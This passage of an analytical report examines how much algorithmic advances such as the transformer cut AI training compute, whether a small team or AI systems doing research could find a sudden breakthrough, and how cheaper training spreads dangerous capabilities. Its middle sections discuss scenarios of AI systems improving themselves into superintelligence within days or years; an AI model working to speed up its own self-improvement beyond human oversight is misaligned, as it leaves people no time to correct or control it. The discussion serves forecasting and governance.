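Because these factors multiply, logarithms are a natural way to compare their shares. The transformer accounts for 72% of the logarithm of the total and the Chinchilla rebalancing for 16%, which together make 88%. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which better data or untested ideas might explain.

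The 2024 study credited the transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain. Its formula assumed that a transformer lowers error by the same percentage at every scale, so an advantage that grew with scale would have looked like continual progress in methods. Byrnes imagines that developers switch to transformers in 2018 and invent nothing else for seven years. If larger budgets make the transformer's advantage ten times bigger in that time, a study could report a further tenfold improvement in algorithms even though they had not changed.

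A commenter on his post objected that the 2024 dataset includes models of different sizes from the same years, so a good fit should be able to separate the effects of time and scale. That is true in principle, but compute budgets rose so steadily that the two are hard to separate in practice, according to the study itself.

The choice of baseline can determine whether any progress is measured. Suppose developers keep training larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

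### The weakness of the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments reached only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure requires extrapolating the curve to roughly 100,000 times as much compute. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, a very small amount of computing for an estimate that covers a decade of AI research.

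The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers, while few have tried to scale LSTMs. Better settings might have narrowed the gap. Earlier research is divided on whether a new design can change the slope. One study of speech models found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, but several others found that changing the design or the optimiser made little difference.

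Commentators sometimes quote other totals because earlier versions of the paper extrapolated to different budgets. Anson Ho cites a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, and Forethought gives 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. Both numbers come from the same experiments as the 3,360 figure, so they don't independently confirm the 22,000-fold estimate.

Mixture-of-experts designs may strengthen the case that gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from these designs as a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites two studies that found it increases with compute. The studies differ on its size, with one estimating sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other twentyfold at 10²⁰.

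### Why a gain can grow with compute

A short calculation shows how a difference in slope turns into a growing saving. Suppose the error above the floor is aC^(−α) for the old method and a′C^(−α′) for the new one. If the old method uses compute C, the new method needs some smaller amount C′ to reach the same error:

a′(C′)^(−α′) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (a′/a)^(1/α′) × C^(α/α′).

The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

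gain = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′).

If α and α′ are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is the same at any amount of compute. If α′ is larger than α, the gain grows with compute.

In an illustrative case, α is 0.10 and α′ is 0.125, so the power of C is 1 − 0.10/0.125 = 0.2. A 100,000-fold rise in compute then multiplies the gain by (10⁵)^0.2 = 10. The table assumes the two methods are equally good at 10¹⁷ FLOP and uses the same rental prices as before.

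| Old method (FLOP) | Cost | New method, same error (FLOP) | Cost | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁷ | $0.22 | 10¹⁷ | $0.22 | 1 |
| 10²² | $22,000 | 10²¹ | $2,200 | 10 |
| 10²⁷ | $2.2 billion | 10²⁵ | $22 million | 100 |

This method would show no benefit on a tiny model, and below 10¹⁷ FLOP it would look worse than the old one, but a company with billions of dollars would find it extremely valuable.

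The gain also depends on whether C is the compute used by the old method or the new one. The formula takes C as the old method's compute and calculates how much less the new method needs to match its performance. If C is instead the new method's compute, the gain is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. The power of C is then α′/α − 1, or 0.25 in this example, so a 100,000-fold rise in compute multiplies the gain by about 18.

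The difference can be large in real measurements. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match an early-style transformer trained efficiently on 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. But a transformer could match an LSTM trained on 1.3 × 10²² FLOP with about 230 times less compute. Their 3,360-fold total appears to use the first kind of comparison. The second is a better guide to how much a new idea reduces the compute needed for something developers can already build.

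### Whether another idea could do the same

This history gives the breakthrough view some support. One design change accounts for most of the reconstructed gain, while years of smaller improvements to the transformer's components added little. If the extrapolation is right, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 2023 budgets is roughly a thousandfold by the more generous way of counting, which matches the saving Byrnes expects from a new learning algorithm. A saving that large from a single idea would then have a precedent.

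Byrnes also suggests, by analogy, that if researchers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after adopting a new approach, a future approach might need little refinement before it became very powerful. He doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence. The Chinchilla correction is a partial counterexample, because developers had used transformers for about five years before anyone found that they were balancing model size and data badly.

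The same precedent gives less support to the idea that a breakthrough would make powerful AI cheap for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give from better chips. Only developers who could afford much larger runs got the gains in the thousands. Using the earlier version of the results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose budgets kept growing, but every 13 months for those who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that slower progress came from the switch to transformers, which was a one-time gain.

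Smaller developers still benefit from an advance that favours scale. In the illustrative table, a model that used to cost $2.2 billion to train costs $22 million with the new method, which many more companies could afford. But the company with $2.2 billion can use the new method too, and its next model will be as good as one that would have cost about 300 times as much before. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how low-budget developers catch up over time, and finds that they eventually do even with this kind of scale dependence added.

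Past advances favoured large training runs, but the next big idea may not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that growing compute budgets made advances that favoured large runs the most useful ones to find. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might look harder for methods that help small runs. The algorithm Byrnes has in mind would have to work well at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023. The transformer shows that one idea can save a great deal of compute at that scale, but it has not made it possible to train a system as capable as a person for $44,000.

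## Who would find the next breakthrough

Eight researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. Their largest version trained for three and a half days on eight chips and took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost around $50 at the prices Denain and Wu assume. The experiments leading up to it cost more, but many universities could have afforded the work, so finding the idea didn't require Google's wealth.

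The next breakthrough could come from a small group using cheap hardware, a large laboratory that can test ideas on much bigger models, or AI systems doing the research themselves. Who finds it will affect how much warning everyone else gets.

### The case for a small group

Byrnes expects general AI to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that their approach will attract little attention or money until it can do things that language models can't. Once it does anything that looks like progress towards general AI, he thinks superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of work away and will arrive within two years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in that time. *AI 2027*, which forecasts that language models will lead to superintelligence, estimates that the same step will take millions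 of person-years.

Byrnes's estimate is low because he expects that the new system will have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human writing, but it's unclear how to take them far beyond what people already know. A program that learns like AlphaZero takes a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to make far better than any human. Byrnes thinks that any obstacle between the new system and superintelligence would also have stopped it from becoming useful. He doesn't expect slow training to hold it back either, because he thinks a run from scratch will take a couple of weeks.

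AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each one with certainty, while a system learning to run a company might have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made an older version of the case. In his scenario, a small team's system gets good at AI research, improves itself, and goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. He thought this could happen quickly because human brains are very inefficient at research, and human institutions even more so. Byrnes doesn't think the scenario needs self-improvement. He expects a system that can do excellent AI research to already be good at everything else, so the most dangerous step will have happened by then. Byrnes could therefore be right about the small team even if AI systems improve themselves slowly.

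### Why valuable technologies rarely jump

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument against sudden jumps in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and that one will already be valuable enough to attract investment and change the world. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so people would have plenty of warning.

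Byrnes lists several ways an AI could outdo people, such as running faster and making copies of itself. A defender of Christiano's view can reply that developers would use these advantages earlier, to make up for other weaknesses, so they wouldn't all arrive at once after the system reached human level. Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle let the new approach become impressive but then kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of further work, and he can't think of one. One possibility is the innate drives that may steer learning in the brain. A team might copy enough of them to get useful behaviour but need years to find the rest.

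The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He thought a capable mind depends on a huge number of separate tools and pieces of knowledge, so no single insight would matter very much. Most innovations are small, and firms copy each other, trade and hire each other's staff, which makes it hard for one team to get far ahead of the world. Better data has contributed a lot to recent progress, which supports Hanson, but the transformer is evidence against him because that one design may account for most of the measured gain in efficiency.

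Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological change, looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends. They found ten events that each advanced a trend by more than a century's worth of progress at its earlier rate. Such jumps are probably rarer in general than in this sample, because the researchers looked mainly at trends where they suspected one.

The ten include the first nuclear weapons, but the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. A better precedent for Byrnes is superconductivity. In 1986 two physicists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than any previously known material. About a year later, other researchers surpassed them with a related ceramic that does so at 93 kelvin, four times the record of 1985.

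### Small new designs as test cases

If small teams can find much better learning algorithms, some of their systems should already do well for their size. The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), or HRM, attracted millions of views on social media for doing so with only 27 million parameters. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, built it with two modules inspired by the brain, a fast one that works on details and a slow one that plans. After training on about 1,000 examples, it could solve hard Sudokus, find paths through mazes and do some of the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. In each ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

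ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives a score of 32%, compared with the 41% that HRM's developers reported on public puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%. ARC Prize considers 32% impressive for such a small model. But when its researchers replaced HRM's two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM. Much of HRM's performance came from a loop that feeds the model's answer back in for revision. Allowing eight passes through the loop during training instead of one doubled the score.

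HRM also can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on, because it learns a separate code for each one. Its developers had to include the test puzzles' example pairs in the training data, though not the answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those pairs alone, without the 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31% on the public set. It had mostly learned how to solve particular puzzles, not a general skill it could use on new ones.

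In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Training took about three days on four H100s, or less than $600 at $2 per GPU-hour, so one researcher with modest resources can beat a larger team's design. When Jolicoeur-Martineau increased the network from two layers to four, and halved the repetitions to keep the computing similar, accuracy on hard Sudokus fell from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because the larger network overfitted. The version that was best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes.

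Later research gives little reason to think the hierarchy itself is a breakthrough. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared separate fast and slow modules with a single shared one, keeping the number of parameters the same. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, and the separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku.

### From puzzles to language

Language is a much broader test. *Stream Recursion Model (SRM)* (2026) reports that the original HRM design couldn't handle language data, and that a modified version performed about as well as GPT-2. Sapient made its own changes to keep training stable. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with a billion parameters, trained in 46 hours on 16 H100s for $1,472. The team skipped ordinary pretraining and used only pairs of instructions and responses. The model learned to predict just the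 responses, and could read each instruction in both directions.

They also trained ordinary transformers on the same data with the same amount of computing. The table shows scores on MMLU and on two mathematics tests, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, 1B, predicting all the text | 10²¹ | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 |
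| Transformer, 1B, with Sapient's training method | 10²¹ | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| HRM-Text, 1B | 10²¹ | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 3B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 58.0 | 77.7 | 48.0 |

HRM-Text beats Llama on all three tests with about 160 times less training compute. But an ordinary transformer trained with Sapient's method matches Llama on MATH and comes close on GSM8K, so most of the reduction in compute comes from the data and the training method. The new architecture adds another eight or nine points.

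Some of the data came from stronger reasoning models, and the $1,472 doesn't include the cost of building those. Another source, the FLAN collection, contains practice questions from several of the benchmarks on which HRM-Text did well. Llama is also easy to beat on training compute, because Meta trained it on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

HRM-Text is still the strongest evidence here that a small company can improve on the transformer for language. But Wang and colleagues haven't tested it above a billion parameters, and Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B* page describes the released model as an early checkpoint, not an instruction-following assistant. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) found no consistent benefit from a fast and slow hierarchy in language models when both levels share one module. Tests of separate modules like those in HRM-Text were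 still under way.

### Learning a new puzzle without retraining

The start-up Pathway has overcome one of HRM's main weaknesses. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 150 million parameters that learns a new puzzle's rule from the puzzle's examples without changing any parameters. It scored 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at a calculated cost of $0.0007 per puzzle, while HRM cost ARC Prize $1.48 per puzzle. By the paper's comparison, the model is 11 times cheaper than a small OpenAI model that scored 34.2%. But the paper also gives a cost of $0.00265 for a run with the same 29.5% score, which would make it only about three times cheaper.

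Two of the paper's co-authors, at Bielik AI and New York University, reproduced the score without access to the model's parameters. Pathway keeps the full training recipe secret, so it is hard for outsiders to find the source of the model's performance the way ARC Prize did with HRM.

The model trained only on ARC-style puzzles, and even on these its abilities are uneven. In one test, the examples showed it how to sort up to four coloured bars by height. It was almost perfect with five bars but got only one of 24 answers right with eight. When one of the examples had eight bars, it got 13 right. Engdahl and colleagues write that early experiments with up to 600 billion parameters follow scaling laws like those of transformers, but they give no figures. Even if they are right, similar scaling wouldn't mean the model needs less compute than a transformer.

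A program can also earn an ARC score cheaply without being much like a general learner. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes Case and Danger's puzzle-solving program, which has no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, more than the Tiny Recursive Model, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle.

### Cheaper attention and cheaper engineering

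Subquadratic, another start-up, is trying to make language models cheaper to use on long documents. It launched a model called SubQ in May 2026 and says its attention method avoids most of the extra comparisons that long texts normally require. Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026) reports that the data company Appen tested SubQ in June and confirmed some of the gains on texts of up to two million tokens. Nobody had yet published a test at the 12 million tokens the company claimed at launch.

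A method like this could help with long-term memory, one of the abilities Hassabis considers missing, but it doesn't help a model learn more from each example. It also may not give its inventor much of a lead. By October, *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues, 2026) had described a rival method that developers can add to an existing model with only a billion tokens of extra training, so a large laboratory could adopt such a method without training a new model from scratch.

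Small companies can also build useful general models with fairly conventional methods. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a 65-billion-parameter language model that the chip-design start-up trained on 12 trillion tokens. That is about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $10 million at the prices used above. The company reports a score of 80.5% on TerminalBench 2.1, a programming benchmark, slightly ahead of a US open-weight model almost eight times as large. It credits much of the saving to an architecture that suits its hardware. Programming is a far broader task than Sudoku, so this is better evidence that small companies can build capable AI, but it isn't evidence of a new way of learning.

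### What large laboratories can test

Denain and Wu's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research computing other than final training runs, though not all of that went to experiments. If only a tenth did, the experiments would still have cost $450 million.

Many past innovations needed far less compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them even if limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. However, among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year.

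Barnett counts a minor adjustment and a major advance as one innovation each. The two largest contributions in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction were the transformer, which was cheap to demonstrate, and the Chinchilla rule, which required training more than 400 models.

More compute also makes some ideas easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat the older design, because it might still be 100 times more efficient, rather than 1,000 times. At a small scale, the same mistakes might hide the advantage completely. A laboratory with large computers therefore needs less skill and luck to recognise an idea whose benefits grow with compute.

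Reasoning training may be an example of a breakthrough that is hard to find without a strong model. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2025 that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer. The training reinforces a model's correct solutions, so the model has to produce some. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 0.16% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, while a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance. A small group trying the method on a weak model could have concluded that it didn't work.

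This advantage would be much smaller for the kind of algorithm Byrnes has in mind. If it can reach human-level ability on a few chips, a small group can see that it works, and having more chips mainly allows more attempts.

### When AI systems do the research

Byrnes expects language models to help with the search only as other research tools do, such as PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. He seems to have underestimated them, since Claude supplied a crucial suggestion for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2025, Byrnes had used that problem as an example of one whose solution might be simple in hindsight and still take a long time to find, but the first proof turned out to be enormous. He also says he isn't sure he would care if language models found the new approach, because he mainly worries about what happens afterwards.

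Other researchers worry about a feedback loop that could start without a new approach. AI systems improve the software, and the better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve it again. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency, and nothing else limits them, each doubling takes

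2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The threshold is *r* = 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8 | 6 | 4 |

With *r* = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about three and a half years, so something would have to stop the process before then. In a 2025 model, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used values of *r* with a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for anything from a slowdown to an explosion.

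Past progress is a poor guide to *r* because researchers' computers were growing at the same time. If larger computers made many of the improvements possible, progress would be slower with a fixed number of chips, and *r* would be lower than estimates based on past progress. Forethought points out that *r* could also be higher if AI systems took over research after computers had grown much larger, because they might find many ideas that don't work at today's scale.

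### Experiments and the division of work

AI systems doing research would also need chips for their experiments. Suppose a human team spends ten days planning and programming an experiment, then ten days waiting for it to run. AI systems that worked 100 times faster would finish the first part in about two and a half hours, but the experiment would still take ten days to run, so research would go less than twice as fast.

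Better researchers could reduce the wait by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping bad ones early or testing ideas on smaller models. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI laboratories to try to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. Their basic model implied that it can do so fairly well, but when they allowed for the need to run experiments near the scale of the largest models, they found that it mostly can't. In November 2025, Anson Ho and Whitfill argued in an Epoch AI newsletter that the debate rested on shakier data and assumptions than most people realised, and that experiments were the best way to improve the evidence.

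Phil Trammell identified another limit in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI. Even with millions of AI researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Trammell argues that models of an intelligence explosion leave this ability out. Gundlach and colleagues found that the modern transformer's components together saved much less compute than their separate gains implied, which shows the problem on a small scale. If a thousand AI researchers each improved one component, their combined gains could fall short in the same way.

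This limit would probably matter less for finding a single simple idea. A million AI researchers could each try a different idea, and only one would have to succeed. But they would still need a way to test whether an idea is good without using much computing.

### Signs of acceleration so far

Some evidence suggests that AI is already making programmers more productive. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This fourfold increase in one kind of output doesn't show that OpenAI is discovering better algorithms four times as fast.

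Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal measure of AI capability had risen steadily, except for an above-trend score from one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment. On 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

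Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI systems could be doing a large and growing share of the work just to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant gains made after the October report. But the October finding came with measurements, so it is better evidence about the rate of progress, and it doesn't yet show the loop speeding up.

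## How cheaper training changes who can build the strongest models

Suppose somebody finds a way to train AI with a hundredth of the computing power, and every developer learns it. A company that can spend $10 million on a training run could then build a model that used to cost $1 billion, while one that can spend $1 billion could build a model that would have cost $100 billion, far more than anyone has spent on a training run.

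Pilz and colleagues call these two changes the access effect, in which more developers can reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect, in which every developer's budget, including the largest, buys better performance. The richest company stays ahead, but many more companies can match its previous model. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, the number of developers who can reach that level matters, as well as who is in the lead.

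How soon others can build a dangerous model depends on how suddenly training gets cheaper. Imagine a model with a dangerous ability that would cost $10 billion to train today. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, a company with $1 billion could build it in one year, a company with $10 million in three, and a university group with $100,000 in five. By the third year, the company with $1 billion would be building models that would cost $1 trillion today. It may have found an even more dangerous ability by then, as Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. They call the time before many others can copy an ability the "critical period", and governments and companies can use it to prepare.

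A sudden thousandfold saving, the size Byrnes expects, would cut the price of the imaginary ability to $10 million. Both companies could build it as soon as they learned the method, and the university group would be only two years behind. The critical period between the two companies would last only as long as the method stayed secret.

This simple model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets the same improvements. In practice, the largest companies have increased their spending much faster than others and become more secretive, and both trends widen their lead. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

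### When the lead shrinks

Because of diminishing returns, extra computing helps the leader less than it helps companies with less computing. The table uses the Chinchilla curve and the rental prices from earlier sections to estimate how far each company's error at predicting text is above the minimum that would remain with unlimited computing.

| | $10 million budget | $1 billion budget | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
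| Before the saving | 0.175 | 0.086 | 0.09 |
| Both save 100-fold | 0.086 | 0.043 | 0.04 |
| The richer company saves 316-fold | 0.086 | 0.036 | 0.05 |

When both companies get an equal saving, the gap in error between them halves. The last row shows a scale-dependent advance with the same illustrative slopes as before. The richer company now gets as much from its $1 billion as it would have got from $316 billion before the advance, but the gap in error is still smaller than it was. In relative terms, though, its lead has grown, because its error has fallen from about half its rival's to about two-fifths.

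The lead can also shrink because some tasks have a ceiling on useful performance. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. A voice-controlled device that needs to recognise only 20 commands gains nothing from understanding rare words. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, further cuts in training costs mainly help everyone else catch up.

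Pilz and colleagues give two reasons a leader might do well anyway. In a contest such as financial trading or a lawsuit, being slightly better than the opponent can be worth a lot. A company that was ahead early may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for example because its AI is built into software they already use.

### The Meek Models analysis

Researchers at MIT have used diminishing returns to argue that small developers will almost catch up. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), they compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that get 1.4 times better value each year and algorithms that get 2.8 times more efficient. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year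 and the leader's 14-fold. After *t* years, the gap in error is

gap = A(3.9ᵗ × C₀)^(−α) − A(14ᵗ × C₀)^(−α),

where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start, A is 1,070 and α is 0.155. The gap grows at first, because the leader's compute pulls away. It peaks after a little over three years, then shrinks as both errors approach zero. The table follows from the formula.

| Years | Leader's budget | Meek developer's error | Leader's error | Gap |
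| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The leader couldn't keep this up for 20 years, since $110 trillion is about what the whole world produces in a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap changes little if the leader's spending stops growing after five years.

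Jayson Lynch, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that people can't expect the largest models to "stay significantly more powerful for long". But the same formula implies that the meek developer trails the leader by more and more years. It takes 1.9 times as long as the leader to reach any given error, so it matches the leader's fifth-year model in about the tenth year, and the leader's tenth-year model in about the nineteenth. If a model becomes dangerous once its error falls to a certain level, the meek developer will eventually build one, but possibly many years after the leader.

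The delay could be longer. The assumed 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms comes from the 2024 study that later experiments called into question, especially for small training runs. Forethought's estimate for developers with a small, fixed amount of compute implies a gain of about 1.9-fold a year. If the meek developer improved at that rate and the leader's progress stayed the same, the meek developer would take 2.7 times as long as the leader to reach each level.

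The analysis also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning or training on AI-generated data, which now account for much of the progress at the frontier. With these methods, a leader could move on to new skills while others were still catching up on the old ones.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use had nearly caught up with the best models by 2025. This comparison shows who can afford to use a good model, rather than who can afford to train one. When the researchers compared models by their number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing. They call the data inconclusive.

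### Why the choice of measure matters

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, by the same researchers and two colleagues, raises the strongest objection to the Meek Models analysis by showing that its conclusion depends on how one measures ability. If a score has an upper limit, such as 100% on an exam, the small developer always catches up in the long run, given continued shared progress. If a score has no limit, the gap generally closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute. That function rises by only a small, fixed amount each time C is squared. Most unlimited measures of AI ability grow faster, so the leader stays ahead on them.

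The length of task a model can complete has no upper limit. If one mistake ruins the whole task, as the earlier calculation about long plans assumed, and the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, the longest task it can complete half the time has about

n ≈ 0.69/ε

steps. The table compares two models before and after each becomes ten times more reliable.

| | Mistakes per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
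| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small developer, before | 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 690 steps |
| Leader, before | 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 6,900 steps |
| Small developer, after | 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 6,900 steps |
| Leader, after | 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 69,000 steps |

The gap between the two models falls from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09 on the short task, but grows from about 6,200 steps to 62,000 when measured by task length.

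*Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours, so once cheap models almost always get a few hours of work right, this engineer has little reason to pay for the best one. The other wants to hand over the longest project possible and will keep benefiting from larger models.

Chess shows how comparing programs with each other and comparing them with humans can lead to different conclusions that are both correct. The best chess programs are still improving and would beat weaker ones, so the developer with the most computing power can stay ahead. But any cheap smartphone can now run a program that beats the world champion.

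Some dangers depend on whether a model reaches a fixed level of ability. If a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, a somewhat better model may not add much danger, and small developers will eventually reach that level if training keeps getting cheaper. Other dangers depend on whose model is better, as in an attack on a computer network with active defenders. A small developer could therefore be permanently behind and still have a model that is dangerous in some ways.

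### What past models show about leaders and followers

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for both effects in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a statistical model to divide each model's MMLU-Pro result into contributions from training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods, and everything else.

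For the best models, compute accounted for about 80% to 90% of performance. The top model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start, while shared progress was worth only a factor of 7.5. This suggests that a company without much compute would have struggled to take the lead, however good its methods were.

Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15%, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold in about two years. If small developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. That level of performance therefore became much more accessible, even while the leaders kept their advantage.

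The study also shows that developers don't all get the same savings. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times more efficiently than a typical small developer. At that ratio, a small developer's $10 million run would do no better than a Microsoft run costing about $165,000. The gap reflects better training data and help from stronger "teacher" models as well as better algorithms. The estimates come from a single exam, and some companies may have prepared their models for that kind of question more than others. Even within companies, efficiency differed 41-fold between a model near the top of the range and one near the bottom. A newcomer may therefore need some time to learn to use a published method well.

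### Why total spending could rise

After the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the usual computing, an Epoch AI newsletter argued in early 2025 that spending would probably rise, though many commentators expected demand for AI chips to fall. Better methods make larger training runs more worthwhile because each run produces a better model. They also make AI cheaper to use, so people may find more uses for it.

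The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch between AI and other things, such as human labour, when relative prices change. If the elasticity is σ, a 1% fall in the price of AI relative to other things makes people use about σ% more AI relative to them. Spending is price times quantity, so

AI spending relative to other spending ∝ (relative price of AI)^(1 − σ).

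If AI becomes 100 times cheaper, the ratio of AI spending to other spending falls to a tenth of its old value when σ = 0.5, stays the same when σ = 1, and rises tenfold when σ = 1.5.

Spending on computers has both risen and fallen as computation got cheaper. From 1945 to 2006, the cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US output in 2000, then declined to about 0.6% as markets filled up, since most people have little use for a second phone. Spending on AI computing has grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved, but this doesn't show that better algorithms caused the growth, because investors might have spent more anyway.

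Epoch AI expects spending on AI to have more room to grow than spending on phones did if AI can replace workers, because businesses already spend so much on wages. About 60% of US output goes to labour. If that money went to computing instead, spending on computing would rise about 100-fold, even without economic growth.

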